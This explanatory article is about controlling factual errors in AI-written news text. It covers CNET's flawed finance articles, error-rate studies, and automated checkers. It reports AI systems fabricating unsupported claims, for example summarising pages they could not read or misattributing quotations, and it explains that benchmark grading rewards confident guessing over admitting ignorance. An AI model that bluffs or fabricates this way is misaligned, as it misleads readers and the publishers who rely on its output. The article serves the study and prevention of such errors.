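# Controlling factual errors in AI-generated text before it is published

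## How false statements reach readers in AI-generated text

Newspapers, search engines, phone makers and shops publish text written by language models, including article summaries, notifications, search answers, podcast scripts and sometimes whole articles. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Some of the statements these models produce are false. Controlling those errors before publication means finding out how often drafts are wrong, having software or people check them, and deciding what to do with a draft that fails. An early and unusually well-documented failure took place at the technology news site CNET in the winter of 2022–23.

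### CNET's finance articles

In November 2022, CNET's personal-finance team began a trial of an in-house "AI engine" that drafted basic explainers. CNET said that editors outlined the articles, then expanded and edited the engine's drafts before publishing them. The team published 77 short articles this way, about 1% of what the site published over the period.

*CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (Futurism, 2023) examines an AI-generated explainer on compound interest. The explainer told readers that if they deposit $10,000 in a savings account that pays 3% once a year, after twelve months "you'll earn $10,300". The saver would earn $300, and $10,300 is the balance including the deposit. The arithmetic is correct, but the word "earn" makes the return look about 34 times as large as it is.

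The same article said that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4% would pay $1,000 in interest every year, although the interest falls as the borrower pays off the balance. It also said that one-year certificates of deposit compound only once, at maturity, but Futurism pointed to banks whose certificates compound daily or monthly. CNET corrected the article after Futurism contacted it. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* counted at least five significant errors in the correction, including confusion between annual percentage rate and annual percentage yield, which includes the effect of compounding.

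CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, had already assured readers that "an editor with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story in the trial. After a full audit, CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. It also paused the tool. Guglielmo described only a small number of the corrections as substantial. Others fixed incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording, and some replaced phrases that too closely resembled other publishers' text, so the 41 articles did not necessarily all contain false statements.

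### Why fluent text can be false

The best-developed explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words from an enormous body of text. The model learns patterns such as spelling and grammar well, and it also learns facts that recur constantly, such as the capitals of countries. It can't infer a stranger's birthday, because no rule leads from a name to a date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it the animals' birthdays. A language model has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it completes the sentence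 with a date even when it hasn't learned the right one.

Kalai and colleagues link the errors a model writes to the errors it makes in classifying statements as valid or invalid. They treat any model as a classifier by counting as "valid" every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model writes errors cannot fall much below twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements, and it misclassifies many statements when the facts follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, they show that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data alone would not solve the problem.

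Later training removes many of these errors but not all of them, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than "I don't know." Developers who use these scores to choose between models favor models that guess.

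Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, while OpenAI says hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The disagreement seems to be partly about the definition of hallucination, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, which would presumably include a refusal. Publishers have to plan for errors on either view.

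The birthday argument fits some published errors better than others. CNET's savings example involved compound interest, which is not a rare fact and is explained all over the web. It looks more like another kind of error that Kalai and colleagues describe, in which a model is too crude to represent a pattern in the data. Summaries differ from both cases because the model is given the facts and has little to recall. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) closely examined 90 news summaries from web browsers with built-in AI and found that outright fabrication was rare. Most of the faults came from imprecise wording as the model compressed or rephrased the article, or from background that it added.

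### Faithfulness and factuality

A hallucination is a statement in generated text that is false or has no support in the source, which is the material the model was given, such as an article, a document or a table of data. A statement can have one of these faults without the other. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary stating that water is odorless is true, but it is still a hallucination because the task was to report the passage. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is right, while factuality is agreement with the world.

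An invented article of three sentences will serve for the rest of the distinctions:

> Eastmere council voted on Tuesday to close the Dock Road swimming pool in June unless it finds a buyer. Engineers found cracks in the roof in January, and councillor Tom Brannick said repairs could cost up to £2 million. The pool opened in 1974.

Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Eastmere council has voted to keep the Dock Road swimming pool, the only one in the town. The pool opened in 1974.

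The vote to keep the pool contradicts the source article, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination in the terminology that *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) follows. "The only one in the town" is an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't mention it. It may well be true, but nobody can tell from the article. The date is faithful to the article. But if the reporter misread a plaque and the pool really opened in 1976, the summary repeats a false statement, and comparing it with the article won't expose the error. If the model had written "1976" instead, the date would have been correct, but the same comparison would have flagged it as an error.

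Most of the disagreement is about additions, which are claims that do not appear in the source. Bao and colleagues use a "benign" category for additions that common knowledge or logic supports and that a reader would accept or even welcome. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) goes further and argues that checking only against the source is unfair to human writers, because they more often add context on purpose, while models more often fabricate it. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" only for claims that are false according to the authority the task names, and they label claims that nobody can evaluate "unknown". They also ask for an explicit rule on which authority takes precedence when two disagree. Such a rule is useful to a publisher because an editor who has not decided whether a summary may contain true facts from outside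 the article cannot say whether "1976" is a mistake.

### Errors that are not inventions

A summary of the Eastmere article can mislead without inventing anything. "Engineers said repairs will cost £2 million" attributes the councillor's estimate to the engineers and drops "could" and "up to". "The council voted to close the pool, and engineers then found cracks" reverses the order of events. The source supports every word of "The council voted to close the pool in June", but the sentence omits the possible buyer.

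The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) contains real cases of all of these. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled it after evaluators at 22 public broadcasters had read more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. One ChatGPT answer attributed a quotation from Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited source had the right name. A Copilot answer from June 2025 described two astronauts' return to Earth in February of that year as a future event. Another Copilot answer presented as fact a claim about NATO's security guarantees that came from an interview with a politician.

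Newspapers also make this kind of attribution error with AI. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, though he had not used those words.

Missing context can mislead readers as much as a wrong figure. According to one ChatGPT answer in the toolkit, climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. In the cited source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a judgement. Without that fact, readers may conclude that climate change seldom matters, when it intensified 25 of the 29 events that could be judged. Checking a draft one sentence at a time is likely to miss this error because the problem is an omission. Catching it requires measuring coverage, the share of the important facts in the source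 that the published text still contains.

### Where an error can be stopped

A publisher can intervene at eight points between deciding to use a model and receiving a reader's complaint, but few publishers use all eight.

1. The choice of task comes first. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, restricted its models to summarising its own published articles or answering questions from them, as it explains in Consumer Reports' *Why are we experimenting with generative AI*. The Associated Press, in the example Gizmodo gives, had software fill information into fixed templates, which leaves little room for invention.
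2. During generation, the publisher controls the model, the instructions and the source material. It can also have the model decline when unsure. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed; wrong answers became rarer, but so did right ones.
3. A checker, which is software and often a second model, then splits the draft into claims and judges whether the source supports each one. A claim is a single checkable statement. Xia and colleagues used a checker of this type as their measuring instrument, with the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unverifiable".
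4. If the checker flags something, the publisher can have the passage rewritten, delete it, or withhold the text, which means publishing nothing.
5. A reviewer is a person who reads the draft before publication and can change or stop it.
6. Fact-checking tests claims against evidence outside the source. It is the step designed to catch the wrong opening date of the Dock Road pool.
7. At publication someone decides whether to release the text, and with what label and links. CNET at first disclosed the machine's part only to readers who clicked on the byline, as PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* recounts. A label stops no error, though it may tell readers how carefully to read.
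8. Correction deals with the escaped error, the one that passes every check. At the American newspaper group McClatchy, journalists reviewing an AI-written article missed a line that left unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the publisher later removed the line without a correction, apparently against its own policy.

CNET's trial relied almost entirely on the reviewer to catch errors. The only automatic check CNET described was a plagiarism tool, which looks for copied sentences and can't detect false ones. In a handful of stories, the tool failed or was used improperly. The company announced extra steps to flag possible misinformation only after the audit.

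### Short versions, new texts and on-demand text

The right combination of controls depends on the product. A summary of a finished article is the easiest to control. An editor has already approved the article, so a faithful summary will be about as accurate as the original, and a checker can compare the summary with the full text. The main dangers, as in the Eastmere examples, are a dropped "could", an added detail that isn't in the article, and a missing condition.

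A new text written from documents or data needs more controls than a short summary. The source may be a set of filings, a spreadsheet or, in CNET's case, little more than an outline. Nobody has yet tested the material as a whole, two documents may disagree, and the model has to select what is important. Where the source is thin, the model fills gaps from its training, so a checker has less to compare the text against, and a knowledgeable reviewer and a fact-checker have more to do. CNET published such texts with controls that might have been adequate for short summaries.

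A system generates on-demand text for one reader at the moment of asking. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, describes the Washington Post's "Your Personal Podcast", which is assembled from each listener's reading history. No editor can read such text before it reaches its audience. The publisher can still choose the task, constrain generation, run a checker and withhold what fails, and people can test the system before launch or sample its output afterwards.

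Some products belong to two of these groups at once. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied are short versions of finished articles, so a checker can verify them using only the article. They are also on-demand text from the browser's maker, so the newspaper that published the article has no chance to review them.

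## Measuring how often drafts are wrong

Published error rates for AI-generated news text range from under 1% of the facts in summaries of local government meetings to 81% of AI assistants' answers, counting even minor faults found by a journalist. Neither figure measures how often a publisher's own drafts are wrong, and a publisher needs that rate to judge whether a checker or a reviewer is worthwhile. Two careful readers can produce a usable estimate from a few hundred drafts.

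### Drawing and labelling a sample

The drafts should be a random sample of ordinary production, taken before editing. Drafts that somebody remembers, or that readers complained about, are a poor guide to the rest.

Error rates can vary widely by subject. In the 2025 study behind their toolkit, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had broadcasters put the same 30 questions to four AI assistants. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant fault, not counting problems with sources, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A sample from a quiet news week will therefore understate the error rate of a product that also has to cover subjects like trade wars.

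Testing on a single day can also mislead. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and in a handful of cases a model gave inconsistent answers.

Refusals should be counted separately, because a model could otherwise lower its error rate by declining to summarise hard articles. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations and runs a public leaderboard of models, reports how many articles each model agreed to summarise. It is worse when a model produces a summary it should have refused to write. When Xia and colleagues collected browser summaries, Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary of a page it couldn't read because the page was blocked by a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. The researchers discarded 484 such summaries in the first round alone.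 That was reasonable in a study of how well browsers summarise articles, but a publisher should keep such drafts in its sample, since readers would have seen them.

Before anyone checks the sample of drafts, the publisher has to write down what counts as an error, including whether additions and omissions do. The safest approach is to record contradictions, additions, wrong attributions and omissions separately and note how serious each one is, so that nobody has to relabel the sample if the publisher later decides to allow harmless added background.

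Two people should label at least part of the sample without seeing each other's answers. Xia and colleagues did this for 269 sentences, and their two annotators agreed on 87%. Because most of the sentences were supported, two people assigning the same mix of labels at random would have agreed on about 61%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (87 − 61) / (100 − 61), or about 0.67. The annotators disagreed on 13% of the sentences, close to the 17% that the study eventually counted as unsupported, so one strict or lenient reader could shift a publisher's rate by several percentage points. Discussing the disagreements can help tighten the definition before the rest of the sample is labelled.

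Comparing two readers' lists of errors also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reader caught 10 of the second reader's 15, which suggests that the first reader catches about two thirds of all errors. If so, the total is about 30, which is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (20 × 15 / 10). The readers found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain undetected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

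The estimate assumes that the readers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find, but some errors are easier to find than others. Both readers of an Eastmere summary will probably notice that it has the council's vote backwards, and both may miss that a "could" has been left out. Easy errors increase the overlap and so lower the estimate. With 14 errors in common, the formula gives a total of about 21, which is the number the readers have already found, so it leaves out any subtle errors they both missed. The result is therefore better treated as a minimum.

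Sample size limits how precisely the error rate can be measured. If 30 of 300 texts contain an error, the measured rate is 10% and the true rate probably lies between 7% and 14%. Finding no errors in 300 texts rules out only rates above about 1% by the usual 95% standard, because a product that gets 1% of its texts wrong will still produce 300 clean ones in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A publisher with 10,000 texts a month could therefore still have about 100 wrong ones among them. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by the number of texts gives this upper limit approximately, so it takes about 3,000 clean texts to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

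### From sentences to whole texts

Checking 300 sentences from 30 summaries is no substitute for checking 300 summaries, and the error rate per sentence can differ greatly from the rate per text, as the browser study shows. In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues had Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, producing 41,331 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each summary sentence with the original article. Its labels matched human ones on 94% of 880 test sentences. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable, meaning that at least one fact in the sentence could not be confirmed or refuted from the article.

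A reader usually sees the whole summary. If each sentence has an 82.8% chance of being supported and errors are independent, a five-sentence summary has about a 39% chance (0.828⁵) of being fully supported.

In practice, errors cluster in certain drafts. A summary of an article with six speakers and a confusing chronology may contain several errors, while a summary of a simple report on a court ruling may contain none. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports this pattern in a test of three AI tools that answered questions about a collection of documents. Most answers had no errors, but Gemini's faulty answers had an average of four each.

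For a given rate of unsupported sentences, more summaries are clean, meaning they have no unsupported sentences, when the errors cluster in fewer summaries. With 17.2% of sentences unsupported, a five-sentence summary contains 0.86 unsupported sentences on average. If no summary had more than one, 86% of summaries would contain an unsupported sentence and 14% would be clean. If all the unsupported sentences were in summaries that were entirely unsupported, 82.8% would be clean. Assuming errors are independent gives 39%, which is between these extremes, but where a real product falls in that range can't be determined from the rate per sentence alone.

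The browsers' summaries averaged nearly ten sentences in the hand-checked sample. If errors in different sentences were independent, about 15% of ten-sentence summaries would be fully supported. The actual shares were 12.1% for Chrome, 25.3% for Edge and 42.1% for Comet, or about 27% overall. Errors clustering in some summaries would explain the higher overall share, although variation in summary length also raises the share.

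The choice of unit even changes which browser ranks first. Edge had a larger share of supported sentences, 88.3% against Comet's 83.4%, but Comet had far more summaries with no errors. Comet's summaries may have been shorter, or its errors may have been concentrated in fewer of them. Fabrication also looks more common when counted by summary. The annotator found made-up claims in nine of the 880 sentences, about 1%, but each was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries contained one.

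To estimate how many drafts will need repair, a publisher needs the error rate per text. The error rate per sentence is more useful for comparing models because it distinguishes a summary with one loose phrase from one that is mostly wrong.

### Why published rates disagree

Other tests give very different figures from the browser study. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) tested four chatbots on summarising transcripts and minutes of local government meetings. Hagar and colleagues used up to 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States. Vectara's leaderboard covers summaries of more than 7,700 articles.

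| Test | Task | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise one article | Sentence | GPT-5.5, validated by people | 17.2% not supported, including 2.5% contradicted |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise one article | Summary | GPT-5.5, validated by people | About 73% not fully supported |
| EBU | Answer a news question | Answer | Journalists | 45% with a significant fault, 81% with any fault |
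| Hagar and colleagues | Answer from a set of documents | Answer | One researcher | 30% with a hallucination |
| CJR | Summarise a meeting | Fact | The test team | Under 1% wrong or invented for the best tool |
| Vectara | Summarise one article | Summary | Vectara's own software | 3.3% for the best model at launch, over 10% for many others |

The assistants in the EBU test had the hardest task because they had to find the news and cite it, whereas a browser summariser is given the article. Sourcing was their main weakness. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant sourcing fault in 31% of them, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, or no source at all. They found a significant accuracy fault in 20%, and 14% lacked important context. A true answer with a bad link counted as faulty in this test, while the browser study had no links to grade.

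Gemini also raised the average. It had a significant fault in 76% of its answers and a significant sourcing fault in 72%. The other three assistants each had a significant fault in between 30% and 37% of their answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

Those answers came from the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, and the assistants had already been improving. The BBC's own evaluators found significant faults in 51% of answers in an earlier round and 37% in this one. These figures are a weak guide to today's assistants, but no newer round seems to have replaced them, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting them in July 2026. Full Fact's newer test found that chatbots answered many questions reliably, but also that they presented outdated information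 as current and gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Length can matter as much as the choice of model. CJR ran each prompt five times, asking for summaries of about 200 and about 500 words. The short summaries had almost no hallucinations, while the long ones had more and contained only about half of the facts in human-written summaries. A publisher should measure coverage on the same sample as errors, because if it measures only errors, it might conclude that its long summaries are nearly as good as its short ones.

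The measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Hagar and colleagues found few invented names or figures. More typically, an answer presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as fact, or described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in the article supported that. A labeller who looked only for wrong names and numbers would have passed most of these answers. Attribution errors were also the largest category in the browser study's hand-checked sample, at nearly a third of the faulty sentences. Often the summary merged two speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". One sentence counted as contradicted was right, because the summary had corrected a mistake in the article.

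The TikTok test is too small to give a precise rate. Hallucinations appeared in 12 of 40 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, even before accounting for the use of a single researcher to label all the answers. NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages in the documents a user uploads, had errors in 2 of its 15 answers, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. NotebookLM may well be more accurate, but its true error rate could be as high as 38%. The paper describes its findings as directional.

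Vectara's rates are much lower than the browser study's rate for whole summaries, partly because Vectara sets a stricter task. It instructs the model to use only the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. When the current test began in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%, so general ability was a poor guide to faithfulness. By May 2026 the best rate on the leaderboard had fallen to 1.8%. Rates are higher for long and technical articles, and about half of the collection is complex material such as device manuals. A newspaper that summarises short news reports might therefore expect fewer errors from the same model.

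The scoring is another reason for caution. Vectara's own detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A summary with one loose attribution may pass, although it would have failed the browser study's test of full support. Vectara sells the detection model and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it advertises both at the end of the article announcing the results. The detection model also makes mistakes. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of them Vectara staff, found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that an open version averaged 66% on whole summaries, where guessing would score 50%. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of sound summaries would give a 10% hallucination rate to a model that never made an error. The leaderboard is probably more useful for shortlisting models than for predicting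 how many of a publisher's drafts will be wrong.

### How often journalists are wrong

Researchers have been counting errors in human-written news stories since the 1930s. They usually send published stories to the people named in them and ask what is wrong. Mitchell Charnley did this with Minneapolis newspapers in 1936, and his respondents reported at least one error in nearly half of the stories. In Scott Maier's survey of 14 American newspapers, published in 2005, the figure was 61%. People named in a story know details that an editor couldn't easily check, but they also care how the story reads and may complain about emphasis as well as facts. The stories had also been edited before publication, so these figures reflect only the errors that editors missed and can't be compared directly with error rates for unchecked AI drafts.

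Printed corrections greatly undercount errors. In a later study, Maier found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the articles in which he had identified factual errors. Corrections are more useful for showing what kinds of errors people make. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 corrected a wrong word, most often the name of a person, place or organisation, and 79 corrected a wrong number, date or unit. One article had "two tons" instead of "20 thousand tons", and another gave a figure per barrel that should have been per gallon.

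Iwamoto and colleagues then checked 620 hallucinated answers from two collections used to test language models. Only one had a wrong order of magnitude, a wrong unit, or a name typed with the wrong Japanese characters of the same sound. The comparison is imperfect because the answers came from quizzes, not news drafts. But the result fits the browser and TikTok studies, in which attribution and interpretation caused more problems than names and figures. Editors used to checking human copy may therefore be looking most closely for the wrong kinds of error.

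Error rates can be compared fairly when people and models do the same job, as they did in CJR's test. Three of the four chatbots tested wrote better short summaries than people did, but people wrote better long ones. People took three to four hours per summary, while the chatbots took about a minute. A publisher can run the same comparison by mixing human-written summaries into its sample without telling the labellers which are which.

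## Checking each statement against its source by machine

A checker compares a draft with its source and flags the claims that the source doesn't support. Here is a short draft written from the Eastmere article:

> Eastmere council has voted to close the Dock Road pool in June. Engineers found cracks in the roof and said repairs will cost £2 million. It opened in 1974.

The draft has two problems. In the article, the £2 million figure comes from a councillor, Tom Brannick, who said only that repairs "could" cost "up to" that much. The draft also leaves out that the closure depends on the council failing to find a buyer.

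### Checks that need no model

The cheapest checks only compare characters. A short program can extract every number, date, name and quoted passage from a draft and search for each in the source. If the draft had given the cost as £3 million or called the councillor "Branick", the program would have found no match and flagged it. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time.

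The program needs rules for equivalent forms, such as "£2m" for "£2 million" or a date for "last Tuesday". Without them, it will flag a lot of correct text. It will also flag any figure the model calculated, such as the pool's age, because the article gives only the opening year. These flags are still worth checking, since CNET's savings account error involved a correctly calculated figure that the sentence described wrongly.

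A stricter rule for quotations is that the words between quotation marks must appear in the source in the same order. This would catch a paraphrase presented as a quotation, like the one The New York Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre, as long as the source included his actual words. It would not catch a real quotation with the wrong speaker, so the ChatGPT answer that attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's words to Volodymyr Zelensky would probably have passed.

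The Eastmere draft passes all of these tests, since June, £2 million, 1974, Eastmere and Dock Road all appear in the article. Hagar and colleagues found few invented names or figures in the answers they examined, so exact matching will probably miss most of what a current model gets wrong. It is still worth running first because it takes very little computation.

### From draft to flag

The remaining errors concern meaning, and finding them takes several steps. First, the checker or another model splits the draft into claims. The draft's second sentence contains two, that engineers found cracks and that engineers said repairs will cost £2 million. Shortening the second claim to "Repairs will cost £2 million" would remove the false attribution before the checker could examine it.

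Each claim then has to make sense on its own, because the checker may see it without the surrounding sentences. For example, "It opened in 1974" becomes "The Dock Road pool opened in 1974". If "it" were mistakenly replaced with "the roof", the checker would flag a correct sentence as an error.

The next step is to find the passage that bears on the claim. The Eastmere article is three sentences long, so the checker can read all of it. For a long source, a program typically ranks the passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and passes the top few to the checker. This saves money but can leave out evidence. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on peer reviews, which are scientists' assessments of each other's papers, after planting errors in some of the reviews. One of their three methods asked a model to gather evidence for and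 against a review before deciding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.26 with the whole paper and 0.15 with selected passages. The other two methods lost little or nothing.

The checker then scores how well the passage supports each claim. The scores in this table are invented:

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the article has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eastmere council voted to close the Dock Road pool in June | The same, "unless it finds a buyer" | 0.81 |
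| Engineers found cracks in the roof of the Dock Road pool | The same, with the month | 0.98 |
| Engineers said repairs to the Dock Road pool will cost £2 million | Brannick said they "could cost up to £2 million" | 0.24 |
| The Dock Road pool opened in 1974 | The same | 0.97 |

The checker flags any claim that scores below the threshold. At 0.5, it flags only the claim about the engineers, and the publisher then has to decide whether to rewrite, delete or withhold the text. At 0.9, it also flags the claim about the vote, because of the missing condition. Editors would disagree about whether that second flag is helpful or fussy.

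The same system can check for omissions, such as the missing buyer, by working in reverse. It splits the article into claims and tests whether the draft supports each one. Most of the claims will fail this test because a summary is supposed to leave things out, so somebody has to mark the important ones first.

Splitting also changes the results independently of the draft's quality. In the table, one of the four claims (25%) is clearly unsupported. If the splitter had separated the vote from the closing month, the figure would have been one in five (20%). Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of what hallucination benchmarks measure, warn that claim-level scores from different splitting rules are not interchangeable for this reason. A publisher that changes its splitter halfway through the year shouldn't compare the figures from before and after the change.

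False alarms also add up over a long text. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, and the publisher holds back any text with a flag. If the false alarms are independent, a text with 20 claims, all of them correct, has a 46% chance of being held back (1 − 0.97^20).

### Entailment models

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. "The pool opened in 1974" entails "The pool opened in the 1970s", but not the other way round. An entailment model learns this relation from many text pairs labelled as entailed, contradicted or neither, and returns a probability for each new pair.

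These models are small by current standards. Tamber and colleagues compared trained checkers, many of them built on entailment, that had between 110 million and 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smallest will run on an ordinary computer, with no fee per check.

Entailment models have trouble with long sources because they were trained mostly on pairs of short texts. A common workaround is to compare the claim with each passage separately and keep the highest score, but some claims need support from two passages at once. For example, "The council voted to close the pool after engineers found cracks" is a fair reading of the Eastmere article, but only if two of its sentences are read together. The entailment models and other ready-made checkers that Lin and colleagues tried did no better than guessing on whole peer reviews. Reviews are especially hard to check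 because they mix facts with opinions and the evidence may be anywhere in a long technical paper.

Entailment models also flag details that the source doesn't mention. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), people marked 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not. An entailment model then checked each answer against a short reference answer. Its results differed from the human labels 474 times, and 468 of those were false alarms. An entirely true answer could be flagged for a detail missing from the reference. A publisher may want this strictness when checking a summary.

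### Language models as judges

The alternative is to give a general language model the source and the claim, and instruct it to decide whether the source supports the claim. A model used this way is usually called a judge. It handles long texts better and can give a reason for its verdict, but its results depend heavily on the instruction.

When Valjakka and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to treat unsupported details as hallucinations, it raised 381 false alarms on the 900 answers and missed 4 errors. When they told it to separate details that were merely absent from the reference from those that contradicted it, false alarms fell to 76, but missed errors rose to 47. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms only from 84 to 54, apparently because it had interpreted the first instruction more leniently. A publisher that has decided whether summaries may contain outside facts therefore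 needs to put that decision in the judge's instructions, because otherwise whether such facts are flagged will depend on the model it uses.

Judges are generally more accurate than small trained checkers, though the gap is modest. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad texts a checker flags and the share of sound texts it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Tamber and colleagues averaged it over four collections of summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 77%, and a checker with 7 billion parameters scored 74%. Larger checkers aren't always more accurate. One with 11 billion parameters scored only about 62%, less than Vectara's open model with 110 million.

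Splitting a text into separate claims did not always help either. GPT-4o scored 77% when it judged whole summaries and 73% when it judged separate claims, although the instructions also differed. Splitting seems to help with longer texts. In the peer-review test, GPT-5.2 judged 80% of sentences correctly but only 58% of whole reviews. A judge can probably check a three-sentence notification whole, but should probably check a full article in parts.

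Until recently the main objection to judges was cost. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested a new kind of judge in October. A decision model doesn't write an answer. It picks a verdict from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option, which makes it much faster and cheaper. The test for agreement with a source used 2,675 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the hallucinations. Two of the decision models matched gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model that the team used for comparison:

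| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad texts missed | Sound texts flagged | Cost of 10,000 checks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 83% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.34 | 0.3 seconds |
| jev | 83% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.83 | 0.3 seconds |
| gpt-6-sol | 83% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $41 | 2.0 seconds |

Each check here covers a whole text. If a publisher instead splits every text into 15 claims and sends the source with each one, checking 10,000 texts would cost roughly $600 with gpt-6-sol and $5 with Perplexity Decider. Most publishers could afford either. The two-second delay could matter more for on-demand text, where a reader is waiting.

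The two judges are equally accurate but make very different errors. Perplexity Decider seldom flags a sound text but misses almost a third of the bad ones, while gpt-6-sol catches nearly all the bad texts but flags more than a quarter of the sound ones. Accuracy alone gives a publisher no basis for choosing between them, and a publisher that relied on it could end up with the opposite of what it needed. Another decision model, gpt-6-luna, was less accurate, scoring 64% on the same texts.

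### Repeated samples and self-checking

A program can also look for errors without using the source. The model writes the same text several times, and the program looks for claims that change from one version to the next. If one version gives the cost of repairs as £2 million, another gives £5 million and a third gives no figure, the figures are probably guesses.

This method works best when a model answers from memory, and it is less suited to summaries. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of it on news summaries by four small open models, with five extra samples for each summary. Given one hallucinated and one sound summary picked at random, the versions scored the hallucinated one worse 52% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that examine the model's internal workings did no better than 68%, and they require access that companies selling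 closed models don't usually give. Sampling is also expensive, because the publisher pays to generate five extra summaries for each one it checks.

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its own draft is right. In the same test, this scored between 59% and 64% on the models' own summaries. Asking the models only to state their confidence scored between 51% and 56%, which is close to useless. These were small models, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so stronger models may well do better.

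However, a model may miss its own errors when it checks a draft. Engineers often estimate the cost of repairs, and a model that has learned this association from its training text may attribute Brannick's estimate to them. The same association then makes the model likely to accept the false claim when it checks the draft. Repeated sampling is good at exposing guesses, but it can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the association is strong enough, all five versions will attribute the estimate to engineers, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

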